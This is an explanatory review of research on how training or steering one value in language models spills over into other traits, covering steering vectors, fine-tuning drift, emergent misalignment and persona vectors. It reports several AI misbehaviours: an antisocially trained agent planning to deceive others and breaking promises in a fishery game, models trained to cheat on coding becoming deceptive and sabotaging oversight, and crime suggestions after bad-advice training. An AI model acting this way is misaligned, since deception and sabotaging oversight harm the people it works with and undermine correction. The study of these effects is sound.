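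The researchers built a vector by subtracting average activations for scenarios about authority from those for scenarios about care. The models then answered a questionnaire about Schwartz's values. The researchers predicted that pushing the models toward care would raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. They also predicted a rise in self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence together) and a fall in conservation (mainly tradition, conformity and security). Of the 84 predictions, six for each of 14 models, 76% had the right sign.

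All six signs were right in eight models, including all four versions of Llama 3.1. In the other six models, only about 16 of the 36 signs were right, roughly what chance would produce. In most of those six, steering had also worked poorly on a questionnaire about the moral foundations. So where the vector worked at all, its effects on other values mostly followed the human pattern.

But two features of the test made the predicted pattern more likely. First, the vector subtracts authority as well as adding care. Conformity and tradition are closely related to respect for authority, so a decline in them may come from the subtraction and doesn't show that a more caring model is less conformist.

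The second is that the questionnaire scores are relative to each model's average answer. Five of the 21 questions concern universalism or benevolence. If steering raises those five answers by one point each and leaves the other 16 alone, the average rises by 5/21, or 0.24, and tradition and conformity appear to fall by 0.24. Psychologists use relative scores because some people agree with everything, but here they can make an unchanged value appear to move in the opposite direction.

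Yu and colleagues also asked the models to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. The theory predicts that steering toward care will make models more liberal, but it did so in only four of the 14, though the paper's main text presents the result as a success. The researchers attribute the other models' results to the noise in a single question and to the training that discourages chat models from taking political positions. That training can't be the whole explanation, because two of the Llama models that didn't become more liberal were base models, which haven't had it. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that moral concerns and political identity move together in models, even though they are associated in people.

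It's also unclear how much the vector represents caring. The scenarios describe wrongdoing, so the care side of the contrast may partly represent the idea of someone being hurt, as opposed to someone disobeying. A model that becomes more sensitive to harm might give more universalist answers without choosing to give up anything to prevent it.

### The same value, two kinds of vector

Abootorabi and colleagues assembled about 26,000 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses one of the 20 values, and a neutral answer. They used several methods to build a vector for each value from these examples, then checked whether the similarities between the vectors matched the whole circle.

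How well the vectors matched the theory depended on the method used to find them. Some methods, including those used for most of the steering vectors described so far, start from the difference between activations for the two kinds of answer. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the similarities between these vectors had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.51 with the theory. Other methods adjust a vector until the model gives the desired answers, without regard to what the activations normally look like. Their correlations with the theory were between 0.03 and 0.12. None was significant, and all were below the 0.22 for the model's unprocessed activations.

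Yet both kinds of vector steered Qwen toward the target value about equally well. The first kind made the model choose the answer expressing that value 9 to 12 percentage points more often, and the second kind 6 to 10 points more often. So two vectors can have nearly the same effect on a target while differing in how they relate to everything else. Whether "benevolence" and "power" oppose each other in a model therefore depends partly on which vectors researchers choose.

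Steering with vectors based on activation differences tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposing ones, relative to the average effect, while the side effects of the optimised vectors had almost no relation to the circle. Part of this contrast may come from the strength of the steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four difference-based methods improved the target by 18 to 20 points, compared with 6 to 8 for the optimised vectors. Across all methods and both models, a good match with the circle predicted human-like side effects only slightly better than strong steering did on one measure, and moderately better on another.

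Neighbouring values might have similar vectors partly because the vectors come from some of the same text. Most of the examples come from a collection of 9,324 arguments, which the researchers turned into about 25,500 examples by using many arguments for more than one value. An argument for helping poor families, for instance, might count as an example of both benevolence and universalism. When Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis favouring arguments with only one label, the correlations fell, but the two kinds of method still differed clearly.

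### When overlap is an error

The overlap between morality and price is an error, because the price question has a right answer that doesn't depend on the morality of a bystander's action. The overlap between benevolence and universalism is harder to call an error, because people who value one tend to value the other, and a model trained on human writing should reflect that.

Such knowledge is useful for predicting people. If the purchasing agent learns that a supplier volunteers at a shelter, it can reasonably guess that the supplier cares somewhat less than average about power. How far it should adjust depends on the correlation. When two traits have a correlation of r, someone who is one standard deviation above average on the first is on average r standard deviations above average on the second. A model that adjusts by more than this exaggerates a real pattern.

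Correlations between human values give a rough way to judge entanglement ratios. When Dang and colleagues steered models along cultural values, they found ratios of 0.72 to 0.81, meaning that the untargeted values moved about three-quarters as far as the target. If the shifts are in comparable units, values would need to correlate at 0.72 to 0.81 across individuals to justify such ratios in a model of one person. The global survey by Falk and colleagues, which measured different traits, found a correlation of 0.71 across countries but none nearly that high across individuals. The same ratio could therefore be far too high for a model describing one person but reasonable for one describing national averages. The ratio also ignores signs, so it can't show whether the other values moved in the direction that the human pattern predicts.

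An accurate correlation between two traits justifies only a guess about one from the other, and doesn't imply that changing one will change the other. In experiments, increasing people's empathy raised their giving a little or not at all, so a model whose generosity jumps whenever someone strengthens its empathy isn't copying human psychology, however strongly the two traits are correlated. Engineers who make the purchasing agent care more about its own side's price have deliberately changed one thing. If hard bargainers are often cold, the agent has good reason to expect coldness from a hard-bargaining supplier, but that doesn't justify becoming cold itself.

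Researchers could test this distinction by steering the agent toward self-interest, then asking it to predict how warm a self-interested stranger would be and to reply to a supplier whose harvest failed. The prediction should stay as accurate as it was before steering. If the agent's own reply gets colder, that is spillover, even if the prediction is perfect. Sun and Zhang found that Qwen represents its own altruism and other people's in partly distinct ways, which gives some hope that a model could know how self-interested people behave without acting on that knowledge.

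Abootorabi and colleagues also found that the best match with Schwartz's circle fell from 0.51 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B to 0.33 in the version trained to follow instructions. They regard this as a loss of structure, which it is if the model has become worse at understanding people. But matching the human circle closely would be inconvenient in a model whose values people want to adjust. Following rules and acting independently are opposite each other on the circle, so a model that shared the human pattern would tend to show less initiative whenever its developers made it follow rules more closely.

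## What training one trait does to the others

Steering affects a model only while someone is adding the vector, so a company that wants a lasting change in its purchasing agent is more likely to train it, perhaps on examples of cooperative dealing with suppliers. When Hunter and colleagues trained models to cooperate, the models became less agreeable, showed less care for the user, and helped more readily with harmful requests. Personality research suggests that cooperative people are also more agreeable, so we might have expected the training to make the models warmer.

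### How far the other traits move

Hunter and colleagues raised each of 24 traits in up to four ways. They described the trait in a system prompt (instructions given before the conversation), put eight example answers in the prompt, trained the model to imitate 50 example answers (supervised fine-tuning), or used reinforcement learning. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

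Untargeted traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target (a median ratio of 0.27). If training makes the purchasing agent more cooperative by one standard deviation, a typical other trait would rise or fall by about 0.27 standard deviations. This ratio is well below the entanglement ratios of 0.72 to 0.81 that Dang and colleagues found for cultural values, but cultural values probably have more in common than 24 traits ranging from spitefulness to a taste for beauty. The true figure may be lower still, because Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once and ignored the sign of the changes, so random variation also counts as spillover.

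Links between traits in people only weakly predicted which traits would shift in the models. Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 turn published correlations between human traits into a prediction for every pair. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the spillover from supervised fine-tuning, and about 0.41 for the pairs most strongly linked in people. The three models' spillover patterns correlated at 0.69 with each other, so they resembled one another much more than they resembled Claude's estimate of the human pattern.

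Practical tests worked better. The best predictor of what supervised fine-tuning would do to one model was what it had done to the other two (0.71). Describing the trait in a system prompt and measuring the side effects also worked fairly well (0.58), and a company can try that in an afternoon.

Spillover was often asymmetric, meaning that training trait A changed trait B by a different amount than training B changed A. This makes it less reliable for a company to find out which harmless traits raise spitefulness by training one spiteful model and seeing what else changes. Predictions made this way had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual spillover from supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.56 for reinforcement learning. Overlap between two directions is symmetric, so it can't explain the asymmetry by itself. The two methods may differ because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model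 to copy everything about the example answers, including their style, while reinforcement learning uses answers the model wrote itself.

### Cooperation without kindness

The table compares some effects of supervised fine-tuning, averaged over the models, with the changes predicted from human correlations. The unit is the spread of the individual results, as in the spillover matrix.

| Trait trained | Trait measured | Change | Prediction |
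|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Agreeableness | −0.52 | Rise |
| Cooperation | Caring about the user | −0.52 | Rise |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 | Fall |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 | Fall |
| Resource acquisition | Spitefulness | −0.17 | +0.3 to +0.6 |
| Narcissism | Spitefulness | −0.05 | +0.3 to +0.6 |
| Narcissism | Honesty-humility | −0.08 | −0.60 |
| Honesty-humility | Narcissism | −0.59 | −0.60 |

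Training for resource acquisition, probably the closest of the 24 traits to plain self-interest, did not make the models spiteful. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a tougher purchasing agent. Training for spitefulness had much wider effects. It raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2, punitiveness by 0.65 and power-seeking by 0.43, so it also made the models somewhat more self-seeking. Worryingly, training for a taste for risk also raised compliance with harmful requests, by 0.65.

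The results for cooperation are harder to explain. A cooperative model might comply with more of what users ask, including the requests to harm, sabotage or retaliate against someone that make up the test of harmful compliance. But that wouldn't explain why the models became more punitive or showed less concern for the user.

There is less evidence about what training for warmth does. Supervised fine-tuning for agreeableness and for caring about the user did not noticeably raise either trait in Qwen3.5-9B or Nemotron, so Hunter and colleagues excluded those runs. Both models are chat assistants and may have started near the top of the judge's scale for caring. Fine-tuning did raise the traits in the base model, and reinforcement learning raised them in all three models.

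### Changes that almost any training produces

The cooperative models' drop in care for the user may have little to do with cooperation. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the other traits, its care for the user fell by 0.99 on average and its compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.56. The drop for cooperation in the table is smaller, at 0.52, though the comparison is rough because that figure is an average over three models.

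Hunter and colleagues call this general slide "drift". Predicting each trait's side effects from the average of the other traits' side effects worked as well as using the system prompts (0.58), and much better than using human psychology. Control training on data that targeted no trait lowered Qwen's care for the user by only 0.34 and raised its harmful compliance by 0.15.

Qwen mostly drifted toward its own base version. Its traits tended to fall where the base version scored lower and rise where it scored higher, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation was still 0.72 after Hunter and colleagues adjusted for a general pull toward the middle of the scale. Qwen's developers had trained it to be a considerate assistant, and further training of almost any kind seems to undo some of that. Fine-tuning for warmth may have failed in Qwen because it had to work against this drift.

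The model that writes the training examples also affects the trained model's traits. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers from three other models. Llama's traits moved toward those of the model that wrote the answers when that model was Qwen3-8B (a correlation of 0.90) or GPT-4.1-mini (0.71), but no more than chance would produce when it was Nemotron. A company that trains its agent on generous answers written by a cold model could therefore end up with a colder agent, even if generosity and warmth are unrelated.

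*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) shows how easily such changes can look like a meaningful link. Terry trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team, using about 100 examples for each. One copy's examples named teams from coastal US states, and the other's named teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative.

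Both copies changed their political answers in similar ways, without a clear lean to either side. Both supported gun rights and abortion more than the original model did. Both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0 out of 9, where the original model answered 5. A researcher who had trained only the coastal copy could have pointed to its answers on abortion and immigration as proof that coastal sports teams and liberal politics are entangled.

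Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions, which the original model avoided, or may just have made them less coherent. When Terry asked the Southern copy to explain a score of 1 out of 9 for gay marriage, it sometimes replied that it should have answered 9.

### Three groups of traits

Because of drift, many training runs taken together are more informative than single cells of the matrix. Hunter and colleagues took 73 to 89 altered versions of each model and subtracted the average change for each method, which removes much of the drift. They then ran a factor analysis on the 19 traits closest to human personality to find groups of traits that rise and fall together. The same three groups appeared in all three models and accounted for about half of the variation. The numbers below are loadings, which measure how closely a trait follows its group.

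- Narcissism (0.86), appetite for risk (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) and resource acquisition (0.51)
- Agreeableness (0.88) and caring about the user (0.83), with punitiveness (−0.68) and spitefulness (−0.44) at the opposite end
- Honesty-humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78) and rule-based ethics (0.75)

Grasping self-interest, warmth and fair dealing mostly varied separately. This fits the suspicion that cooperation training made the models colder through drift, because cooperation and warmth are in different groups. The groupings also suggest that pushing a model to be more acquisitive could make it more willing to take risks, though Leng and Nguyen found only a weak link when they steered models toward risk and measured selfishness. But the factor analysis can't prove that the groups are independent, because Hunter and colleagues used a version that forces the factors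 to be uncorrelated.

The groups were much harder to find in the model's activations than in its behaviour. In the earlier version of the experiment, the direction common to all kinds of training made up about half the length of each shift in activations. Behaviour in that version fell into six groups, but only one, which Hunter and colleagues labelled Empathy, appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

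### Training a model to distrust people

Hunter and colleagues judged every trait from written answers, so they counted a model as cooperative if its answers sounded cooperative. *Social Priors* instead tests what models do with money after training on documents about other people's motives.

The researchers wrote four sets of about 12,000 documents, such as news articles, policy briefs and forum threads, about how people use AI assistants. The sets described the same tasks and differed only in the users' main motive, which was to help others, exploit others, advance their own legitimate goals or just get the task done. In one group of matching documents, the users are academics reviewing a field of study. In the prosocial version they want to make the findings accessible to the public, and in the antisocial version they leave out contrary evidence to mislead funders. The researchers trained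 three copies of Qwen3-32B on each set. The documents described users and weren't examples of how to answer them.

In the Trust Game, the model had $10 and could send any whole number of dollars to another player, and the experimenter tripled the amount sent. The researchers showed the model a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had either returned a substantial amount or kept nearly everything. In some games, a random device with the same record determined how much came back, and the rest still went to the other player. The table shows the average amount sent.

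| Who decides the return, and their record | Original | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $6.21 | $8.60 | $7.26 |
| User of an AI assistant, generous | $5.99 | $8.60 | $3.66 |
| Random device, generous | $5.13 | $8.90 | $8.98 |
| Person, exploitative | $3.93 | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative | $3.64 | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The antisocial models sent an exploitative person $0.08 and a device with the same record $7.19. A purely selfish player would send nothing in either case, because little of the money comes back. So the antisocial models seem to be refusing to let a person take advantage of them more than acting selfishly. But they may also have largely ignored the device's record, since they sent it only $1.79 less when the record was bad.

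The length of the record also mattered. After only three bad exchanges, the prosocial and antisocial models both sent a person nothing. After ten, the prosocial models sent $4.30, which is odd because more evidence of exploitation should not make a player more trusting.

The models' questionnaire answers about trust didn't match how much money they sent to a person they had no record of. The original model scored 4.00 out of 5 on trust in people and the antisocial models scored 1.67, yet the original model sent $1.54 and the antisocial models sent $3.47. With a different set of prompts the gap was smaller, but the antisocial models still sent more, at about $4.10 compared with $3.50.

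Expected returns don't explain the difference. The original model predicted it would get $11.30 back if it sent all $10, and the antisocial models predicted $9.73. A selfish player should send everything if it expects $11.30 back and nothing if it expects $9.73. The researchers asked for the forecast and the decision separately, and the models apparently didn't base one on the other.

### Dark answers and generous gifts

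The antisocial training also changed the models' answers about themselves. On a Dark Triad test, the share of answers indicating psychopathy rose from 2% to 96%, Machiavellianism from 22% to 96%, and narcissism from 12% to 86%. On prompts designed to detect emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training), the models' average alignment rating fell from 84 to 23 out of 100.

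They became suspicious of users too. They attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while the original model and the other trained models did so for at most 2%. They also gave slightly less help with harmless requests and more with malicious ones. On a scale from 0 (refusing) to 1 (helping directly), the average for malicious requests rose from 0.03 to 0.27.

In the Dictator Game, the antisocial models gave an average of $3.02 out of $10, though the three copies differed greatly. The original model gave a person nothing. The gift triples in this version of the game, so giving the other player a dollar costs only 33 cents. If antisocial attitudes were tightly linked to generosity, the antisocial models should have given very little.

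The researchers also trained models on a second antisocial set of documents, which they had rewritten to avoid describing how AI assistants behave, in case the models were just imitating badly behaved assistants. These models were as distrustful as the first ones and gave the psychopathic answer 90% of the time, yet they gave away $9.39 out of $10.

So a model that almost never chose the psychopathic answer kept all the money, while models that nearly always chose it gave nearly all of it away. Predictions of their gifts based on the Dark Triad test would have been badly wrong. The large gifts aren't enough to call those models altruistic, because they might have favored the larger total that tripling creates, or the training might have damaged their ability to understand the game.

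### A fishery with one exploiter

The antisocial models did behave badly in a longer game. Five agents share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, the 50 left become 100 again, so they can keep fishing indefinitely. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own long-term income.

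Groups of five original models lasted all 12 months in all five runs. When the researchers replaced one agent with an antisocial one, none of the 15 groups lasted that long, and the average group lasted 3.7 months. The antisocial agent took 23.3 tons in the first month, while the others took 10 each. In every run, its private notes for that month included a plan to mislead the other agents, and it later broke its stated promises in 32 of 39 requests. In one run, it planned to take 12 tons when the limit was 10, noting that the excess could be "easily explained away".

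The antisocial agent still took more than it had promised after the others had visibly kept to 10 tons. Expecting everyone else to empty the lake could justify its first catch, since it should then take what it can while there are fish left, but not what it took after that. Training that described exploitative users had therefore made the model itself exploitative. Sun and Zhang found some separation between Qwen's own altruism and its expectations of others, but training can evidently change both.

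The antisocial agent's behaviour also lowered its own income. Agents in the original groups caught about 113 tons each over the 12 months. The published measure of inequality implies that the antisocial agent caught only about 60 tons before the lake collapsed, assuming the other four had similar totals. The agent was exploitative and short-sighted, which isn't the same as being self-interested in the economist's sense.

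Prosocial training didn't improve on the original model. One prosocial agent among four original ones did little harm, and 14 of 15 such groups lasted the year. But groups made up entirely of prosocial agents lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs. The document training also made the models prone to ignoring the required answer format. The researchers gave every model extra training to fix this, but some of the damage probably remained.

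### What the other explanations leave unchanged

The antisocial documents are unpleasant to read, so their tone might have caused the changes. To test this, the researchers trained another model on stories of bad luck in which nobody was to blame. It did not become suspicious of users, and its descriptions of them rarely mentioned manipulation. But it sent less in the Trust Game than the original model, about $2.50 compared with $3.50, so a gloomy tone may have some effect on transfers.

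The researchers also tried to undo the effects by steering the models' activations along a direction for negative emotion, which they built by combining vectors for anger, disgust, fear and sadness and subtracting joy. The prosocial and antisocial models differed along this direction, but steering by up to four times that difference changed transfers by at most $0.13. Without steering, the models sent $5.74 and $4.08, respectively. Much stronger steering had larger effects, but it moved the models far outside their normal range.

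Limiting how far the models could move along the Assistant axis, a direction that tracks a model's distance from its usual assistant character, slightly reduced transfers in both groups and widened the gap between them from $1.77 to $2.26. Steering along a direction built from persona vectors changed transfers by no more than $0.09. These results don't rule out a role for emotion or character, but training can evidently change how a model treats people without depending much on the directions researchers know how to find.

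Several details changed when the researchers repeated the experiment on another model, OLMo-3.1-32B. The antisocial version sent a stranger $1.10, less than the original's $2.30, so the mismatch between stated trust and transfers disappeared. It still sent more to an exploitative device ($3.50) than to an exploitative person ($1.50), but the prosocial version sent the device even more ($6.50).

A single antisocial agent again ruined the fishery in all 15 runs. However, OLMo was worse at managing the lake even without one. Its original version kept the fishery going for the full year in only three of five runs, and all-prosocial groups never did. The effect of one antisocial agent looks robust, but the exact amounts in the Trust Game are specific to Qwen.

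### Training on payoffs alone

Dark Triad statements and stories about exploiters both describe bad people, so it isn't surprising that a model trained on them becomes colder. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o on self-interest with nothing but payoffs. They used 400 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first, each with a worked calculation of the best choice. One copy learned to maximise its own expected payoff. Another learned to maximise

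U = (1 − κ) × own payoff given what others are likely to do + κ × own payoff if the other player acts the same way

with κ = 0.5. The second term comes from Kant's idea that one should act only on rules that everyone could follow.

In a simplified example, both players move at once. Each gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 90 and the other gets 34. A player who thinks the other has a 30% chance of cooperating expects 48.1 points from cooperating and 53.6 from defecting, so a self-interested player defects. For the Kantian player, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 48.1 + 0.5 × 81 = 64.6 and defecting is worth 0.5 × 53.6 + 0.5 × 38 = 45.8, so this player cooperates. This doesn't require altruism or warmth, because the formula puts no weight on the other player's payoff.

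The original GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first, compared with 30% for people. When the other player had moved first and cooperated, the original cooperated 98% of the time, the Kantian copy 89% of the time, and the self-interested copy never.

The self-interested copy was much less selfish in other games. In the Trust Game it returned money 55% of the time, although keeping everything would have paid more. In one version of the Ultimatum Game it always rejected an offer of 15 points, even though rejection left it with only 10. This may be partly because it had learned to choose the uncooperative option as the second player, which was always the right answer in its training examples. Lu and colleagues also fitted a formula that combines κ with Fehr and Schmidt's two parameters. The dislike of being ahead, β, fell from 0.61 in the original model to 0.22. That is close to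 the human estimate of 0.24, but pure self-interest requires a β of zero.

Lu and colleagues next asked the models about self-driving cars that must either sacrifice their passengers or kill 20 pedestrians. All the models strongly favoured saving more lives. The models then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy a car programmed to do so. The self-interested copy's ratings averaged 87.5 when the imagined fellow passenger was a coworker and 20 when it was a family member. The Kantian copy's ratings averaged about 66 in both cases.

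The buyer is in the car both times, so its own risk is the same. The drop therefore looks more like loyalty to family, which was not part of the training, than self-interest. Lu and colleagues instead interpret it as self-interest responding to personal stakes. The self-interested copy also showed no interest in a car that protects its passengers at all costs, which a selfish buyer would surely want.

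In the last application, two copies of the same model ran competing firms for 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to produce. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of 1.47, and firms that colluded perfectly would charge 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit and the other encouraged the models to undercut their rival.

| Prompt | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested | Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
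| Undercutting | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

The original model cooperated most with its rival, which made it the worst for customers. This is another reason not to treat cooperation as kindness, since a purchasing agent that cooperates readily with suppliers could cost its own company money.

The Kantian copy's formula implies higher prices, although its low prices look like a success for moral training. Lu and colleagues suggest that the low prices reflect a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. However, each firm's profit is highest when both charge 1.93, so a firm that considers what would happen if both chose the same price should want to charge more. With κ = 0.5, the best price when both firms reason this way is about 1.71, and the Kantian copy charged less than that under both prompts. It seems to have learned something beyond its formula, perhaps a general idea of fairness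 that extends to customers. With only three runs per prompt, the result could also be partly chance.

Training on payoffs did not make the models less safe in the ways Lu and colleagues tested. The fine-tuned models resisted attempts to get around their safeguards better than the original GPT-4o, did better on a test of social bias, and were about as accurate on factual questions. Lulla and colleagues also trained GPT models on a few dozen to a few hundred short examples, but those models became much colder. The most likely reason is that a table of payoffs describes self-interest without describing an unpleasant person. But Lu and colleagues didn't measure empathy, so the self-interested model could have become colder without these tests detecting it.

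## Whether the traits travel together as parts of a character

Models may learn what sort of person makes selfish choices along with the choices. If so, self-interest and coldness could change together without sharing a direction, because both belong to the character the model is imitating.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model first learns to predict text, and that doing this well requires imitating many real people and fictional characters. In this account, later training turns the model into a chatbot by refining one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training on a certain answer to a prompt makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

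### What a selfish act reveals

Marks and colleagues consider the strictest version of the idea somewhat too strong. In that version, training works like updating the probability of each character the Assistant could be. Suppose there are only three such characters, and the training examples show the Assistant keeping all the money in a Dictator Game.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of keeping everything | Probability after one example | Probability after three examples |
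|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate | 90% | 10% | 56% | 2% |
| Tough but friendly | 5% | 50% | 16% | 14% |
| Cold exploiter | 5% | 90% | 28% | 84% |

The probability that the Assistant is cold rises from 5% to 84%, even though none of the examples contains a cold word. This result depends heavily on how often the friendly bargainer keeps everything. If it did so 90% of the time, as the exploiter does, the two characters would end up equally likely, at 49% each.

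The reason for the act matters too. If the player were instructed to keep as much as possible, all three characters would probably obey, so the examples would not be evidence of which one the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues use this to explain inoculation prompting, in which researchers rewrite training prompts to include an explicit request for the bad behaviour. Models trained to write insecure code can become malicious in general, but not if the prompts contain a request for insecure code.

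The explanation predicts that spillover will be broad, that traits will combine as they do in people or fictional characters, and that the spillover will be similar whether researchers use a prompt, a few examples or training. It doesn't predict how strong the link between selfishness and coldness should be, because nobody has measured that link in the text that models learn from. The link is weak among real people, but many fictional characters are both selfish and cold.

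### From bad advice to bad conduct

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples from one narrow area starts behaving badly in many others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers from a single area, such as health, law or car maintenance. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers in the same areas had no such effect.

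Wang and colleagues compared the activity of 2.1 million SAE features before and after training. They steered with the 1,000 that had increased most and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misconduct. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misconduct, and subtracting it from the versions trained on bad examples suppressed it. The feature became more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the tests showed no misconduct.

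Training a model on bad advice about car maintenance led to emergent misalignment. Such advice doesn't read like a villain's speech, so this is good evidence that the model was drawing on a character. Reinforcement learning, which gave the model only a score for each answer, also led to emergent misalignment. One model trained this way mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

However, not all the characters were villains. Six of the ten features related to sarcasm, satire or understatement, and a model that parodies bad advice isn't necessarily cold. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase errors. When the researchers trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Cheating for a better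 score is arguably closer to self-interest than giving bad car advice is, so training a model on self-serving behavior doesn't always give it all the traits of a villain.

The misconduct was also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to realign a model that had learned to write insecure code, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. A switch between characters would explain this, but so would any shallow change to the model.

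Anthropic found a similar pattern in its work on persona vectors. Training two small models on wrong answers to maths problems made them more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to making things up. These changes matched shifts along the corresponding persona vectors, even for traits that the training data was not meant to teach. How strongly a dataset activated each trait's vector also predicted which traits training on it would strengthen.

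The researchers could limit the changes by using the vector to steer the model toward the unwanted trait during training, then removing it afterward. Because the vector already supplied the shift that the bad examples would have produced, training built less of that shift into the model. The models kept nearly all their general ability, which they did not when the researchers steered against the trait after training.

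This shows that changes along persona vectors help produce the spillover, but not that the traits form one character. Malice and flattery are an odd combination in a person. Training on wrong answers may instead have weakened several good habits at once, much as almost any further training made Qwen3.5-9B less considerate in Hunter and colleagues' experiments.

### Learning a link from stories

A more direct test is to invent a link between two traits and see whether a model learns it. In an experiment from *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, on 8,000 short stories about people. In half of the stories, a helpful character started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something. In the other half, a dismissive character talked about crows instead. Some stories left out the trigger, and a second set of stories swapped the animals.

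In ordinary chats after training, the model copied the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, it favoured the dismissive characters' habit instead. Helpfulness is unrelated to bees, so the link must have come from the stories. Selfishness and coldness could become entangled in the same way if they often occur in the same characters. A company could create that link by accident if it trained its purchasing agent on stories in which every tough negotiator is rude.

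Models also picked up preferences that no character stated. In some stories, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they disliked the work and preferred comforting people. After training on these stories, Kimi chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories. Stories with the opposite body language raised the figure to 66%. The stories changed what the model chose to do, not just how it sounded, though neither choice had a downside for the model.

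The stories contain only humans, so strictly speaking they aren't evidence about the Assistant. The researchers note that their results may therefore conflict with the persona selection model. A looser version of it could say that language models learn how a type of person behaves and apply this to any character who resembles that type. The resemblance needn't be very close. In another pair of story sets, the model copied the helpers' habit 30% of the time, and about 20% of the time it copied the habit of the people who asked for help. The same process might explain how documents about exploitative users made Qwen3-32B exploitative.

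### A map of the characters

If chatbot training picks one character from many, the others should still be in the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and found the directions along which the roles differed most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles.

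In all three models, the main direction ran from roles such as bards, ghosts and tricksters to reviewers, analysts and consultants, with the default assistant close to the consultants. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the model's average activations when it answers as the default assistant, minus the average over all the roles. Steering away from the Assistant end made models more likely to take on other identities and often gave them a mystical, theatrical style.

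A version of Gemma without chatbot training had almost the same main directions, which suggests that they come from the text Gemma was first trained on. But the researchers measured its directions by running it on answers the chatbot version had written, so some of the similarity may come from using the same answers.

The Assistant Axis measures how closely a model resembles its default assistant character, not how kind or selfish it is. The narcissist and the hoarder were among the roles least like the default assistant in Gemma and Llama, but so were the fool and the zealot. Warmth seems to vary along other directions as well. In Qwen, the third most important direction had caregivers and counsellors at one end and hackers and spies at the other. In Llama, the third direction separated altruists and idealists from robots and mathematicians. A model can therefore move away from its usual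 character without becoming selfish, and could probably become colder without moving far along this axis.

### Shared machinery is not a shared trait

Two characters with opposite preferences can rely on the same part of a model. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and recorded which task it completed. They used these choices to estimate how much it favoured each of 6,000 tasks, then found a direction in its activations that predicted the estimates.

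Gemma then played other characters, including a cruel man who enjoys suffering. His preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, yet the direction found in the Assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. The direction therefore tracked, at least to some extent, what the current character favoured. Harmful responses scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones along this direction when Gemma answered as the Assistant, but 1.15 higher when it played the cruel man.

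The direction also affected choices. On average across six characters, steering toward one task and away from the other raised the chance that Gemma would choose the first from about 5% to about 95%. On open-ended questions, adding the same vector made the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian.

A Dictator Game shows why this is different from a shared trait. Suppose one number in the activations represents how attractive an option is to the current character. For a selfish character, the number is 4 for keeping $100 and 1 for splitting it, and for a generous character these values are reversed. If researchers add 4 to the number while the model reads about splitting the money, both characters will split it, and if they add 4 while the model reads about keeping the money, both will keep it. Someone who ran only the first test might mistake this measure of attractiveness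 for an altruism vector.

The same mechanism could make selfishness and coldness look entangled. The favoured option is keeping the money in selfish examples and brushing someone off in cold ones. If both sets of activations include a signal that an option is attractive, the selfishness and coldness directions will overlap even if selfish characters are no colder than anyone else.

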